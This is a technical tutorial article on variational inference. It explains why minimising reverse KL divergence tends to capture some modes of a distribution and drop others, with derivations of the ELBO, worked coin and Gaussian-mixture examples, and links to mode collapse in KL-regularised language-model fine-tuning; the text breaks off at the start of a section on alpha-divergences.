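# Variational inference with reverse KL divergence: why it favours some modes and what that explains about fine-tuned language models

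## Approximating a probability distribution, and the two directions of KL divergence

Variational inference is a method in statistics and machine learning for approximating a target probability distribution that takes too much computation to calculate exactly. An analyst picks a family of simpler distributions, such as Gaussians (bell curves), and an optimisation algorithm searches it for the member closest to the target. The usual measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is smaller when two distributions are more alike. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and most variational methods minimise the direction called reverse KL. When the target has several separate peaks, the resulting approximation often concentrates on one and gives the others almost no probability.

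Developers of language models also minimise a reverse KL divergence, though they seldom describe it that way. After training a model to predict text, they fine-tune it to earn a high reward, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. Fine-tuned models tend to give less varied answers than the models they started from. Reverse KL is a common but disputed explanation for this loss of variety.

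### Bayes' rule and its normalising constant

Many of the distributions that people approximate come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some data have come in. Suppose a box holds two kinds of coin. Nine in ten are fair, and one in ten lands heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it three times and gets three heads. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the tosses: 0.9 for a fair coin, 0.1 for a biased one. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which is 0.5³ = 0.125 for a fair coin and 0.8³ = 0.512 for a biased one. Prior times likelihood comes to 0.1125 and 0.0512. These two numbers do not add up to 1, so one divides each by their sum, 0.1637, and gets the *posterior*: 0.69 for fair and 0.31 for biased. For a hypothesis z and data x, the rule reads

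p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the normalising constant. Statisticians also call it the evidence, because it is the total probability of the data across all the hypotheses.

With two hypotheses, the sum has two terms and is easy to do by hand. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, give a simple model in which the sum has too many terms to compute. Each of n data points comes from one of K clusters, and we know neither the centres of the clusters nor which cluster each point belongs to. The evidence is then a sum over all Kⁿ ways of assigning points to clusters, which comes to about 7 × 10²³ terms for 3 clusters and 50 points. Real applications can be worse. Jordan, Ghahramani and colleagues (1999), in *An Introduction to Variational Methods for Graphical Models*, discuss a diagnostic database that links about 600 diseases to about 4,000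 symptoms. On a set of standard cases, the usual exact algorithm has to handle roughly 150 yes-or-no variables jointly, which means about 10⁴⁵ combinations.

The numerator is always easy to compute. In the coin example, we can find that "fair" is 2.2 times as probable as "biased" (0.1125 divided by 0.0512) without adding anything up. Many problems are like this. We can easily compute the value of a target distribution, written p from here on, at any single point up to an unknown constant, but computing the constant itself or any average over the whole distribution is infeasible. The target need not be a posterior, since many distributions in statistical physics have the same form.

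There are two standard ways to approximate the target distribution. One is sampling, for which the dominant method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It runs a random walk through the hypotheses, with rules that ensure that in the long run it visits each one in proportion to its probability under the target. Given unlimited time the samples are exact, but the walk can be slow, and it can be hard to tell whether it has run for long enough. The other is variational inference, which uses optimisation to find a close match to the target within a simpler family of distributions. It tends to be faster and copes better with large data sets, but it isn't guaranteed to be exact, since the target may lie outside the family. Blei and colleagues would use MCMC on a small data set that took 20 years to collect, and variational inference to fit a model to a billion documents for a search engine. They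 also warn that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the posterior because of the objective it optimises.

### KL divergence in both directions

Write q for the approximation. The two KL divergences between q and the target p are

forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Both formulas average a log ratio of probabilities, but forward KL weights the average by the target and reverse KL by the approximation. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that the names refer to the order of the arguments when p is fixed and q is optimised. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Variational objectives and KL Divergence* also describe forward KL in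 terms of data compression, as the average storage wasted by encoding data from p with a code designed for q.

Single terms in these sums can be negative, but the total never is. The proof takes one line. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = p(x)/q(x), multiply by q(x) and add up over the outcomes to which q gives some probability:

−KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) ≤ Σ ( p(x) − q(x) ) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

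So reverse KL is at least zero, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the two distributions in the proof shows the same for forward KL.

The asymmetry is easiest to see with two outcomes. Let the target be a fair coin, p = (0.5, 0.5), and let q put more and more probability on heads.

| q (heads, tails) | Reverse KL, in nats | Forward KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
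| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.685 | 2.761 |
| (1, 0) | 0.693 | infinite |

For the second row, reverse KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Forward KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511. The gap grows without limit further down the table. If q gives no probability to tails, which happens half the time, reverse KL is log 2 = 0.693 nats and forward KL is infinite. If the roles are exchanged, so that the target is a coin that always lands heads and q is a fair coin, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is 0.693 nats. Reverse KL is therefore infinite when q puts probability where the target has none, but can be small when q leaves out something the target contains.

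If the family contains the target p and the optimisation succeeds, minimising either divergence gives q = p, where both are zero. The direction affects the best available approximation only when the family does not contain the target.

### Why reverse KL is the practical choice

Adding up 10²³ terms to compute a KL divergence is also impractical, so analysts estimate it by drawing samples and averaging the log ratio over them. For reverse KL, the samples have to come from q, which belongs to a family the analyst chose to be easy to sample from. At each sampled point, the computer evaluates log q(x) and the log of the unnormalised target. Leaving out the normalising constant shifts the score of every candidate q by the same amount, so it doesn't change which candidate is best. The resulting score, with its sign reversed, is the evidence lower bound.

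Forward KL is an average over the target p, so estimating it directly requires samples from p. We approximate p in the first place because those samples are hard to get. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) make this point in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*. They add that training samples from the target eventually include every mode, whereas an algorithm that sees only samples from its own approximation can miss a mode completely because none of those samples land there.

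In other areas of machine learning, the training set, such as a collection of text or photographs, consists of samples from the target. Maximum likelihood training picks the parameters that make this data most probable, which amounts to minimising forward KL. Language models learn to predict text this way. When developers fine-tune a model on a reward, they have no samples from the target, only the model's own answers and a score for each.

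Besides being convenient, reverse KL can avoid implausible parameter values. The Gaussian that minimises forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target. If the target has two equal, narrow peaks at −5 and 5, that Gaussian is centred on 0, where the target has almost no probability. The University of Edinburgh notes point out that predictions based mainly on implausible parameter values are unlikely to be sensible. A Gaussian fitted by reverse KL would cover only one peak. It would understate the uncertainty, but the values it produced would be plausible.

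### Modes, mode-seeking and mode collapse

In elementary statistics, a mode is the highest point of a distribution, but in this literature the word refers more loosely to a region where a distribution concentrates probability. The region with the highest peak can hold less probability than another region. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) uses a target made of one tall, narrow Gaussian and one short, wide one, and the wide one can hold more probability. For a language model, a mode is a group of similar answers, such as all the solutions to a geometry problem that use the same construction.

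A divergence is *mode-seeking* if minimising it over a limited family tends to yield an approximation that fits some modes well and leaves others out. It is *mode-covering* if the approximation tends to stretch over all of them. Minka also uses the older terms "exclusive" for mode-seeking and "inclusive" for mode-covering. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, and forward KL is mode-covering.

*Mode collapse* is the outcome in which an approximation or a trained model has lost modes that its target or starting model had. Soletskyi and colleagues reserve the term for models that could have represented every mode but still concentrate on a few, whereas Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, apply it to a family that cannot represent the target.

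Missing some modes can be harmless. In the clustering model above, the names of the clusters are arbitrary, so with 3 clusters every solution appears 6 times in the posterior, once for each ordering of the names. An approximation that finds one of these copies loses nothing by missing the other five. Sometimes more concentration is even the goal. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies a method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences to strengthen its mode-seeking tendency, in the hope of better answers. Collapse is harmful when the missing modes differ in ways someone cares about, such as when they represent rival explanations of the data or different correct solutions.

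### Origins

The method comes from statistical physics, where mean-field theory replaces the many interactions acting on a particle with their average effect, so that each particle can be treated separately. In 1987, Peterson and Anderson applied the idea to Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network, in *A Mean Field Theory Learning Algorithm for Neural Networks*. They replaced the slow random sampling of earlier algorithms with a set of deterministic equations, and training ran 10 to 30 times faster. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp separately proposed a variational algorithm for a similar network in 1993. In a 1999 tutorial, Jordan and colleagues set out a general framework for probabilistic models, with reverse KL as the measure of fit, and Blei and colleagues reviewed the subject for statisticians in 2017. Jordan and colleagues had already noted in 1999 that the mean-field approximation,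 which treats the variables as independent, has a single mode and does poorly on a target with several.

### Three places where modes can disappear

Minimising reverse KL over a restricted family of approximations can drop a mode of the target entirely, as an example from Minka shows. Two binary variables are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4, and the approximation must treat them as independent. Any independent pair that sometimes produces (0, 0) and sometimes (1, 1) also sometimes produces (0, 1), which has probability zero under the target, so its reverse KL is infinite. The reverse KL is finite only for the approximation that always produces (1, 1), at log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 nats, and the one that always produces (0, 0), at log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The optimum is therefore (1, 1) every time, which gives no probability to an outcome that has probability 1/4 under the target.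 A better optimiser would not help, because this solution is the exact minimum. Sheng and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for continuous targets with well-separated components, and find that the outcome depends heavily on how the components lie relative to one another.

Training can miss a mode even when the approximation is flexible enough to include it. Soletskyi and colleagues fitted a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one, to a target made of two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, one holding a third of the probability and the other two thirds. When each cloud's centre was 2.5 standard deviations from the origin, gradient descent found both clouds. At 3.1 standard deviations, it could end with only one. The flow could represent both, and doing so would have given a lower reverse KL, so the failure came from the path that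 training took from its starting point.

An optimiser may find the exact optimum of its objective and still return a narrow distribution, because the optimum is itself narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is common when developers fine-tune language models on a reward with a KL penalty. The target distribution is then the starting model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and normalised, where beta is the weight of the penalty. At beta = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If two correct answers earn equal rewards, the target keeps the starting model's ratio between them, so an answer that was a thousand times rarer than the other stays a thousand times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues find that, under such settings, the usual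 intuition about mode-seeking and mode-covering divergences is a poor guide. The number of modes that survive depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the starting model's probabilities.

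## The evidence lower bound and how it is maximised

Variational algorithms maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead of minimising the reverse KL directly. The ELBO equals the logarithm of the unknown normalising constant, minus the reverse KL. The constant is the same for every approximation, so the approximation with the highest ELBO in any family also has the lowest reverse KL.

### Deriving the bound

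Write p̃(z) for the unnormalised target and Z for the constant, so that p(z) = p̃(z)/Z. In a Bayesian problem, p̃(z) is the prior times the likelihood, also called the joint probability, and Z is the evidence. The derivation starts from the definition of reverse KL:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z) )

The log of a ratio is a difference of logs:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(z) log q(z) − Σ q(z) log p(z)

Now replace log p(z) with log p̃(z) − log Z. Since the probabilities q(z) add up to 1, log Z comes out of the sum:

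KL(q||p) = Σ q(z) log q(z) − Σ q(z) log p̃(z) + log Z

Rearranging gives

log Z = [ Σ q(z) log p̃(z) − Σ q(z) log q(z) ] + KL(q||p)

The expression in square brackets is the ELBO. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. Because reverse KL is never negative, the ELBO is never greater than log Z, which is where the name comes from.

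Blei and colleagues note that the early literature derived the bound differently, using Jensen's inequality, under which the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Applying it to Z = Σ q(z) · p̃(z)/q(z) gives log Z ≥ Σ q(z) log( p̃(z)/q(z) ). This proof is shorter, but it does not show that the gap is exactly the reverse KL.

The coin example from the previous section is small enough that we can compute everything. After three heads, the joint probability is 0.1125 for a fair coin and 0.0512 for a biased one, so Z = 0.1637 and log Z = −1.810. Here are the numbers for five candidate approximations.

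| q (fair, biased) | Σ q log p̃ | −Σ q log q | ELBO | Gap to log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −2.578 | 0.693 | −1.885 | 0.076 |
| (0.687, 0.313) | −2.431 | 0.621 | −1.810 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −2.185 | 0 | −2.185 | 0.375 |
| (0.265, 0.735) | −2.763 | 0.578 | −2.185 | 0.375 |
| (0, 1) | −2.972 | 0 | −2.972 | 1.162 |

The gap in the last column is the reverse KL. For the first row, it is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.687) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.313), or 0.076. The second row is the exact posterior, so its gap is zero. In a real problem we would have only the middle three columns. We could still see that the second row is the best of the five, but we couldn't tell that it is the exact posterior.

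### Expected log joint and entropy

The ELBO is the sum of two terms:

ELBO(q) = E_q[ log p̃(z) ] + H(q)

E_q means an average over q. The average of log p̃ is the expected log joint, and H(q) = −Σ q(z) log q(z) is the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is. *Black Box Variational Inference* (Ranganath, Gerrish and Blei, 2014) explains that the expected log joint favours approximations that concentrate on values of z that account for the observations, while the entropy favours those that spread over many values.

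Maximising either term alone would not give the posterior. The expected log joint is highest when q puts all its probability on the highest point of p̃, which in the example means certainty that the coin is fair. Entropy is highest when q is (0.5, 0.5), whatever the data. The optimum is the posterior only when the two terms have equal weight. If entropy had half the weight, the optimum would be proportional to p̃ squared, and the probability of a fair coin would rise from 0.69 to 0.83.

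The terms have older names in statistical physics, where −log p̃(z) is the energy of a state z and the negative ELBO is the variational free energy. Sign conventions differ, and Fox and Roberts, in *A Tutorial on Variational Bayesian Inference*, use "energy" for log p̃(z) itself.

In Bayesian problems there is another useful way to split the same quantity:

ELBO(q) = E_q[ log likelihood ] − KL(q || prior)

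This version is a measure of how well q explains the data, minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. At the exact posterior of the coin example, it equals −1.64 − 0.17 = −1.81. *Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) points out that without the penalty, the optimal q would put all its probability on the value with the highest likelihood. In the example, q would give probability 1 to the coin being biased, because three heads are more likely from a biased coin, even though the prior makes fair coins nine times as common.

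### Bayes' rule as the solution of an optimisation problem

If q can be any distribution, the ELBO is highest when the reverse KL is zero, which happens only when q = p. For a Bayesian target, this means that Bayes' rule gives the solution to an optimisation problem defined by the prior and the likelihood.

The result is a special case of a more general formula. For any function h for which the sum below is finite,

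log Σ prior(z) exp(h(z)) = max over q of { E_q[h(z)] − KL(q || prior) }

and the maximum occurs only at q(z) ∝ prior(z) exp(h(z)), where ∝ means "proportional to". Setting h to the log-likelihood gives Bayes' rule. Probabilists call the formula the Gibbs variational principle or the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, trace the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 textbook by Solomon Kullback, one of the two people after whom KL divergence is named. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it using little more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative, and obtains the optimum of KL-penalised fine-tuning from the same identity by setting h to reward/beta.

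In statistics, the result is associated with Zellner's *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (1988). Zellner treated inference as a process whose inputs are a prior and a likelihood, and whose outputs are a distribution over hypotheses and the evidence. He measured the information in each as an average log probability, then looked for the output distribution that brings the total output information as close as possible to the total input information. That distribution is the posterior given by Bayes' rule, which makes the two totals equal. Zellner concluded that Bayes' rule is 100% efficient, since it neither loses nor adds information.

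In one of several comments printed with the article, Kullback pointed out that Zellner's criterion is the KL divergence from the output distribution to the posterior, so the result follows immediately and the page of calculus proving it is unnecessary. Zellner replied that he had kept the longer proof because it extends to other problems, such as giving the prior and the likelihood unequal weights, where the solution is no longer Bayes' rule. More fundamentally, José Bernardo saw no reason to accept an average log-likelihood as a measure of information, and asked what it was information about.

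Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) share Bernardo's doubt. In *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, they argue that Bayes' rule comes out as the unique optimum because of the measure Zellner chose. By that measure, a distribution more tightly concentrated on the true value than the posterior has lost information, though most people would call it more informative. The theorem is therefore weak as an independent argument for Bayes' rule, but variational inference relies only on the algebra, which shows that an objective we can evaluate has the exact posterior as its unrestricted optimum.

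It follows that an approximation can go wrong in only two ways. Let q* be the member of the family with the highest ELBO, and q̂ the member that the algorithm actually returns. Then

KL(q̂||p) = [ log Z − ELBO(q*) ] + [ ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q̂) ]

The difference between log Z and ELBO(q*) comes from restricting q to a family, and it is zero if the family contains the target. The difference between ELBO(q*) and ELBO(q̂) comes from imperfect optimisation. In the previous section, the independent pair of binary variables lost a mode entirely because of the restriction, and the normalising flow lost one because of the optimisation. In most applications we know neither Z nor q*, so we cannot measure either difference. But if a new starting point gives a higher ELBO within the same family, the earlier run must have stopped short of the optimum.

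Knoblauch and colleagues go further, calling variational inference the optimal approximation within its chosen family and methods that minimise other divergences suboptimal. They reason that exact Bayesian inference maximises the ELBO over all distributions, and variational inference maximises it over the family. Their conclusion is true almost by definition, because they judge every method by the ELBO. They acknowledge that other divergences often work better in practice with mean-field families, where maximising the ELBO tends to give approximations that are too concentrated.

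### Coordinate updates

The oldest way to maximise the ELBO applies to mean-field approximations, in which q is a product of separate factors, q(z) = q₁(z₁) q₂(z₂) … q_m(z_m). Coordinate ascent improves one factor at a time and holds the others fixed. Write E₋ⱼ for an average over all the factors except qⱼ. As a function of qⱼ alone, the ELBO is

Σ qⱼ(zⱼ) E₋ⱼ[ log p̃(z) ] − Σ qⱼ(zⱼ) log qⱼ(zⱼ) + constant

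The constant holds the entropies of the other factors. Apart from that, this is the ELBO of a one-variable problem whose unnormalised target is exp(E₋ⱼ[log p̃(z)]). Nothing restricts qⱼ, so its optimum is that target, normalised:

qⱼ(zⱼ) ∝ exp( E₋ⱼ[ log p̃(z) ] )

The algorithm applies this update to each factor in turn and repeats the cycle until the ELBO stops rising. Each update finds the exact optimum for its factor, so the ELBO can never fall unless the code has an error. The result is only a local optimum, however, and on a target with two modes it may cover just one of them.

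Blei and colleagues work out the updates for the clustering model of the previous section, with data points of variance 1 around each centre. The approximation has a mean m_k and variance s_k² for the centre of each cluster k, and a probability r_ik that point i belongs to it. The updates are

r_ik ∝ exp( m_k x_i − (m_k² + s_k²)/2 )

m_k = Σᵢ r_ik x_i / ( 1/σ² + Σᵢ r_ik )

s_k² = 1 / ( 1/σ² + Σᵢ r_ik )

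where σ² is the variance of the prior on the centres. Suppose the current estimates put two centres at 0 and 3, with equal uncertainty, and a data point lies at 1. Its weights are proportional to exp(0) = 1 and exp(3 − 4.5) = 0.22, so it belongs to the nearer cluster with probability 0.82. Once every point has its probabilities, each centre moves to the weighted average of its points, shifted slightly towards the prior mean of 0. Then the cycle starts again.

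The solution the algorithm finds can depend on where it starts. Blei and colleagues ran it on image data ten times, each from a different random starting point, and it reached a different ELBO each time. These were different fits, because solutions that differ only in the names of the clusters have equal ELBOs. The method is attractive because it is fast. It sorted 10,000 images into 30 clusters by colour orders of magnitude faster than a standard MCMC program.

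The update requires a formula for the average of log p̃, which only some models have. Even for those models, researchers long had to derive the equations by hand. *Variational Message Passing* (Winn and Bishop, 2005) automated this for a broad class of models. A user of their software draws the model as a network of variables, and the program updates each variable using information from nearby ones.

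### Gradients estimated from samples

For other models, the usual method is stochastic gradient ascent. The approximation q_θ has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. At each step, the algorithm estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which the ELBO rises fastest, and moves θ slightly in that direction. The estimate can be noisy as long as it is right on average.

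There is a complication. The ELBO is an average over samples from q_θ, and changing θ changes which samples appear. One solution is the score-function gradient, which reinforcement learning researchers know as REINFORCE. Differentiating the ELBO gives

∇ELBO = Σ ∇q_θ(z) ( log p̃(z) − log q_θ(z) ) − Σ q_θ(z) ∇log q_θ(z)

The last sum equals Σ ∇q_θ(z), and it is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the remaining sum, ∇q_θ(z) equals q_θ(z) ∇log q_θ(z), which turns the whole expression into an average over q_θ:

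∇ELBO = E_q[ ∇log q_θ(z) · ( log p̃(z) − log q_θ(z) ) ]

The algorithm estimates it by averaging the product over samples from q_θ. Ranganath and colleagues called their version "black box" because the user only has to supply a function that computes log p̃(z), and the same code handles everything else. The variables can be discrete, and p̃ need not have a derivative.

This estimator is noisy, even in the coin example. Let θ be the log-odds that q gives to a fair coin, with q starting at (0.5, 0.5). The derivative of log q_θ is 0.5 for the sample "fair" and −0.5 for "biased", and the values of log p̃ − log q are −1.492 and −2.279. A "fair" sample gives a gradient estimate of −0.746, and a "biased" sample gives 1.139. Their average, 0.197, is the correct gradient and moves q towards the posterior, but half of all single-sample estimates have the wrong sign.

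Subtracting a constant from log p̃ − log q leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇log q_θ averages to zero. For the same reason, the unknown log Z doesn't affect the average gradient. If the constant here is −1.885, both samples give exactly 0.197 and the noise disappears. In real problems some noise always remains, but subtracting a well-chosen multiple of ∇log q_θ, called a control variate, reduces it. Ranganath and colleagues use control variates and also omit from each parameter's estimate any terms of the model that don't involve the corresponding variable. They warn that without such measures the noise can be too great for the estimator to be useful. With them, their method made better predictions on health-care data than an MCMC method that takes similar effort to set up, and reached them much faster.

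The alternative is the reparameterised gradient, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced to variational inference. It draws random noise from a fixed distribution and transforms it into a sample from q_θ. A sample from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for example, is z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian. The ELBO becomes an average over ε, whose distribution does not depend on the parameters, so we can differentiate inside the average. Writing s(z) for the slope of log p̃ at z, we get

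∂ELBO/∂μ = E_ε[ s(μ + σε) ]

∂ELBO/∂σ = E_ε[ ε s(μ + σε) ] + 1/σ

The mean moves uphill on log p̃. The 1/σ term, which comes from the entropy, always widens the Gaussian, while the other term narrows it near a peak. One sample of ε per data point can be enough for each step, as in the basic algorithm in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019).

Using the slope of log p̃ makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. Suppose the unnormalised target is exp(−z²/2), and q is a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The true gradient for the mean is −3. One reparameterised sample gives −3 − ε, which has a standard deviation of 1. One score-function sample gives −3.58ε − 3ε², which also averages −3 but has a standard deviation of about 5.6. Without a control variate, the score-function method would need about 31 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

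Reparameterisation is usually the better choice where it is possible, but it requires continuous variables, a differentiable target, and an approximation we can write as a smooth function of noise from a fixed distribution. *A Tutorial on Parametric Variational Inference* (2023) notes that many models do not allow it, and for those we can use the score-function gradient, which is more general.

### Comparing approximations by their ELBO

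The ELBO reliably ranks approximations to the same target, but using it to compare different models is riskier. Researchers often treat the ELBO as a stand-in for the evidence and choose the model with the higher value. Suppose one model has a log evidence of −100 and a gap of 5, and another has a log evidence of −102 and a gap of 1. Their ELBOs are −105 and −103, so researchers would choose the model with the lower evidence because its posterior is easier to approximate. Blei and colleagues say that choosing models this way sometimes works in practice but has no theoretical justification.

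Even for a single target, the ELBO combines every kind of error into one number. In the table above, (1, 0) and (0.265, 0.735) both have an ELBO of −2.185. The first gives no probability to a biased coin, which has a posterior probability of 31%, while the second gives some probability to both possibilities but wrongly makes the biased coin more likely. A higher ELBO would not guarantee that an approximation had kept every mode.

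## Why reverse KL leaves modes out

As the coin example in the first section showed, reverse KL penalises an approximation q heavily for putting probability where the target p has none, and much less for leaving out part of p. A simple distribution often cannot cover two separate modes without also covering the gap between them. When it can't, the approximation with the lowest reverse KL may cover only one of the modes.

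### How the penalty works

Each outcome x contributes q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ) to the reverse KL. Suppose q gives some outcome a probability of 0.1. If p also gives it 0.1, the contribution is zero. If p gives it one in a thousand, the contribution is 0.46 nats, and if p gives it one in a million, the contribution is 1.15 nats. If the outcome is impossible under p, the contribution is infinite.

With the numbers swapped, p gives the outcome a probability of 0.1 and q gives it one in a million. The outcome then contributes 0.000001 × log(0.00001), or about −0.00001 nats, to the reverse KL, and this contribution approaches zero as q(x) does. The same outcome would add about 1.15 nats to the forward KL.

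Minka calls a divergence "zero-forcing" if p(x) = 0 forces q(x) = 0. Such a divergence prevents false positives, which are outcomes possible under q but not under p. It does not prevent false negatives, which are outcomes possible under p but not under q.

Leaving out a mode still adds to the divergence, through the terms for other regions. The probabilities in q must add up to 1, so any probability missing from one region must be in another, where q is then larger than p and the log ratio, log(q/p), is positive.

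### The price of omission

That cost has a simple formula when the modes are well separated. Suppose p is a mixture of components that do not overlap, and q matches one of them exactly. If the component has weight w, then q(x) = p(x)/w wherever q has any probability. The log ratio is therefore log(1/w) at every such point, and so is its average:

KL(q||p) = −log w

*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on training fast video generators to imitate slower ones, proves this result and a more general one. If q lies entirely within the region of one component but does not match it exactly, then

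KL(q||p) = KL(q||component) − log w

The first term is never negative, so the reverse KL is at least −log w when q is confined to a region that holds a share w of the target's probability.

| Share of the target left out | Lowest possible reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.30 |
| 99% | 4.61 |

Distance does not appear in the formula, so losing a mode 1,000 standard deviations away increases the divergence as much as losing one of equal weight 10 standard deviations away. Losing five small modes has the same effect as losing one large mode of equal total weight. The divergence rises as the share that q keeps gets smaller, but very slowly at first, so losing a small mode adds little. *CoDMD* concludes that reverse KL never penalises the absence of a mode, which is true of the individual terms in the sum but not of the total.

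The general formula also shows that the optimum can be a lighter component if the family fits it better. Suppose two components have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the family can match the lighter one exactly but can only get within 0.5 nats of the heavier one. The divergence is 0.51 + 0.5 = 1.01 nats if the approximation keeps the heavier component and 0.92 nats if it keeps the lighter one, so the optimum is the lighter one.

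Samples from q do not show whether q has missed a mode. If q perfectly fits half of the target's probability mass and leaves out the rest, log p̃(x) − log q(x) equals log Z − 0.69 at every sample. The values would be the same if q matched the whole target and Z were half as large. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a comparison of variational methods, warns that the ELBO and other scores averaged over q are less sensitive to mode collapse. It also tests an "evidence upper bound", which equals log Z plus the forward KL. This score detects missing modes but, like forward KL, is hard to compute without samples from p.

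### Fitting one Gaussian to two

Let p be an equal mixture of N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1), written as N(mean, variance), and suppose we must approximate it with a single Gaussian. The Gaussian with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and variance as p. This is N(0, 17), because each component has variance 1 and the distance of the component means from 0 adds 4² = 16. The table compares N(0, 17) with a Gaussian that matches one component and with the Gaussian centred on 0 that has the lowest reverse KL.

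| Approximation | Reverse KL, in nats | Forward KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1), one component | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| N(0, 17), same mean and variance as p | 2.10 | 0.72 |
| N(0, 12.1), best centred fit by reverse KL | 1.87 | 0.76 |

The components of p hardly overlap, so the reverse KL of q = N(4, 1) is −log 0.5 = 0.69. The forward KL averages log(p/q) over both components. On the right-hand component, q has twice the density of p, so log(p/q) is −0.69. On the left-hand component, q is tiny, because the log density of a Gaussian falls with the square of the distance from its centre. The centres are 8 apart, so log(p/q) averages 8²/2 − 0.69 = 31.3 there. The forward KL is the mean of these two values, 15.3.

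The forward KL of N(0, 17) is ½ log 17 − log 2 = 0.72. Its reverse KL is high because it puts 37% of its probability between −2 and 2, where the target has only 2.3%. At 0 its density is more than 700 times that of the target. It also puts 15% of its probability below −6 or above 6, where the target again has 2.3%. A narrower Gaussian puts less probability in these outer tails, so the best centred fit has a variance of 12.1 instead of 17. But it still covers the gap, and its reverse KL is far higher than that of N(4, 1).

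An optimiser may not find the one-mode fit, because the covering fit, N(0, 12.1), is a local minimum of the reverse KL with respect to mean and variance. Gradient descent that starts with a wide Gaussian near 0 can end at the covering fit, even though a fit to either component would have a much lower divergence.

### When the modes are close together

Moving the modes closer together hardly changes the reverse KL of a Gaussian that covers only one, but it greatly reduces the reverse KL of a Gaussian that covers both. With the components at −2 and 2, the best Gaussian centred on 0 has a reverse KL of about 0.23, whereas N(2, 1) has 0.63, so covering both is now better. The two kinds of fit tie when the components are at about −2.8 and 2.8. Beyond that point, the reverse KL from covering both keeps growing, roughly with the square of the distance, while the reverse KL from covering only one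 stays at 0.69.

Margossian and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, fit the same kind of target with a Gaussian whose variance is fixed at 1. When the components are at −1 and 1, they overlap so much that p has a single flat-topped peak, and the best approximation is centred on 0. When they are at −10 and 10, centring the Gaussian on 0 gives a local maximum of the reverse KL. By the formulas above, the reverse KL is about 43 nats there, compared with 0.69 when the Gaussian is centred on either mode.

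The example shows where a theorem in the same paper stops holding. If p is symmetric about a point and log p is concave, which rules out separate peaks, then the best approximation from a symmetric family has exactly the right mean, even if its shape is wrong. Margossian, Rankin and Saul (2025), in *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference in the Presence of Even and Elliptical Symmetry*, extend the guarantee to single-peaked symmetric targets whose log densities are not concave, such as those with heavy tails, and to many other divergences, including forward KL. The guarantee does not cover the approximation's overall width, which can be far too small or too large. For targets with several peaks, they cite separate work that guarantees the correct mean for forward KL and for some divergences that favour covering even more strongly, but not for reverse KL.

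*Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk, 2026) gives a more general explanation. If p is its own mirror image, and the family contains the mirror image of each of its members, reflecting a best approximation gives an equally good one. If there is only one best approximation, it must be its own reflection, so it shares the symmetry of p. The example with components at −4 and 4 has two best approximations, one near each component. Both have the wrong mean, and which one an optimiser returns depends only on the starting point or chance.

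Reverse KL can leave out part of a target even when the target does not have two separate peaks. Marks and colleagues construct a target on a sphere that is symmetric around an axis, and approximate it with a single round patch of probability of fixed width. When one parameter of the target is below a critical value, the patch that minimises reverse KL is centred on the axis. Above that value, a circle of positions around the axis are equally good, and the patch sits at just one of them.

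### Alpha-divergences

Reverse and forward KL are two members of a larger family, the alpha-divergences. In the convention that Minka uses, the formula for two normalised distributions is

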